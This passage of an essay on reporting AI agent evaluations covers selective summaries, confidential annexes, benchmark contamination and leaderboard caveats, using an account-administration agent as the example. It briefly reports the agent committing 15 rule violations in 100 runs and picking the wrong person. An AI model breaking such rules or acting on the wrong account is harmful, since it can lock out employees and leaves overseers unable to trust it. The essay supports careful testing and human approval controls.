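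A short version may keep the good results and leave out the bad ones. To prevent this, the company can require the paragraph to include any result that affects who may use the agent or how closely somebody must supervise it. Under this rule, the paragraph must include the cases where the agent chose the wrong person, but the screenshot size can go in the annex.

A fuller statement could also help somebody misuse the console. If it disclosed that mail stays readable on signed-in devices for an hour after an account is disabled, or that access to the file-sharing service must be removed separately, a departing employee would know how to keep access. Those details belong in a confidential annex, which the company can share with its security team, the console's vendor and an outside auditor. The public paragraph can say that the tests didn't cover every connected system.

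Confidentiality shouldn't extend to the results. The company can report the 15 violations in 100 runs without describing the task that produced them. The public then has to trust the company's summary, but an auditor can help by reading the annex and confirming that the paragraph reflects it fairly, including the unfavourable findings.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may train models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen a description of the test may recognise it. Some published scores appear to show this effect, but the evidence is often ambiguous. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of legal work, Opus 5 met every criterion in 23.58% of the public tasks, compared with 11.7% of the tasks that the benchmark's owner, Harvey, keeps private.

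The lower private score could be due to prior exposure to the public tasks, harder private tasks, or more criteria per private task. Opus 5 met almost the same share of individual criteria in both sets, 93.74% and 94.1%. Anthropic also ran the public tasks with its own version of the test software, while Harvey ran the private ones.

Keeping some tasks private is still a sensible precaution. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, from PYMNTS, describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that process both images and text. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes measures against contamination, such as a private test set, but it also encourages benchmark builders to publish their data and scoring software.

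A gap statement can leave out the wording of the tasks. The company can publish the number and kinds of tasks, with a few examples it no longer uses, and keep the rest in the annex. For a retest, it can write new tasks with the same mix of similar names, expired sessions and refused changes. It would need to run the new tasks in both the test account and the live console, since they might be easier or harder than the old ones.

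Finally, many readers will ignore the caveats. Steel's leaderboard has a note beside each score, and some notes contain serious caveats. According to one, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading in its run of Claude Fable 5.1, which makes the score hard to compare with the others. The leaderboard still ranks all the scores in one column, and anyone who copies the ranking is likely to omit the notes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts the share of tasks completed instead. A reader could therefore see very different percentages for the same agent on the two websites without knowing why.

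Putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the result helps more than adding caveats. An example is "45 of 60 live tasks involving fictional employees". Someone can still shorten that to "75%", but they have to deliberately leave out the task count and the limit.

The company can also enforce some limits through the console, so that they don't depend on anyone reading the report. Since it hasn't measured wrongful deletions in live use, it can give the agent's role no permission to delete accounts. It can require an administrator's approval before the console disables an account. When the supplier changes the model, the company can suspend the agent's access until someone repeats the tests.
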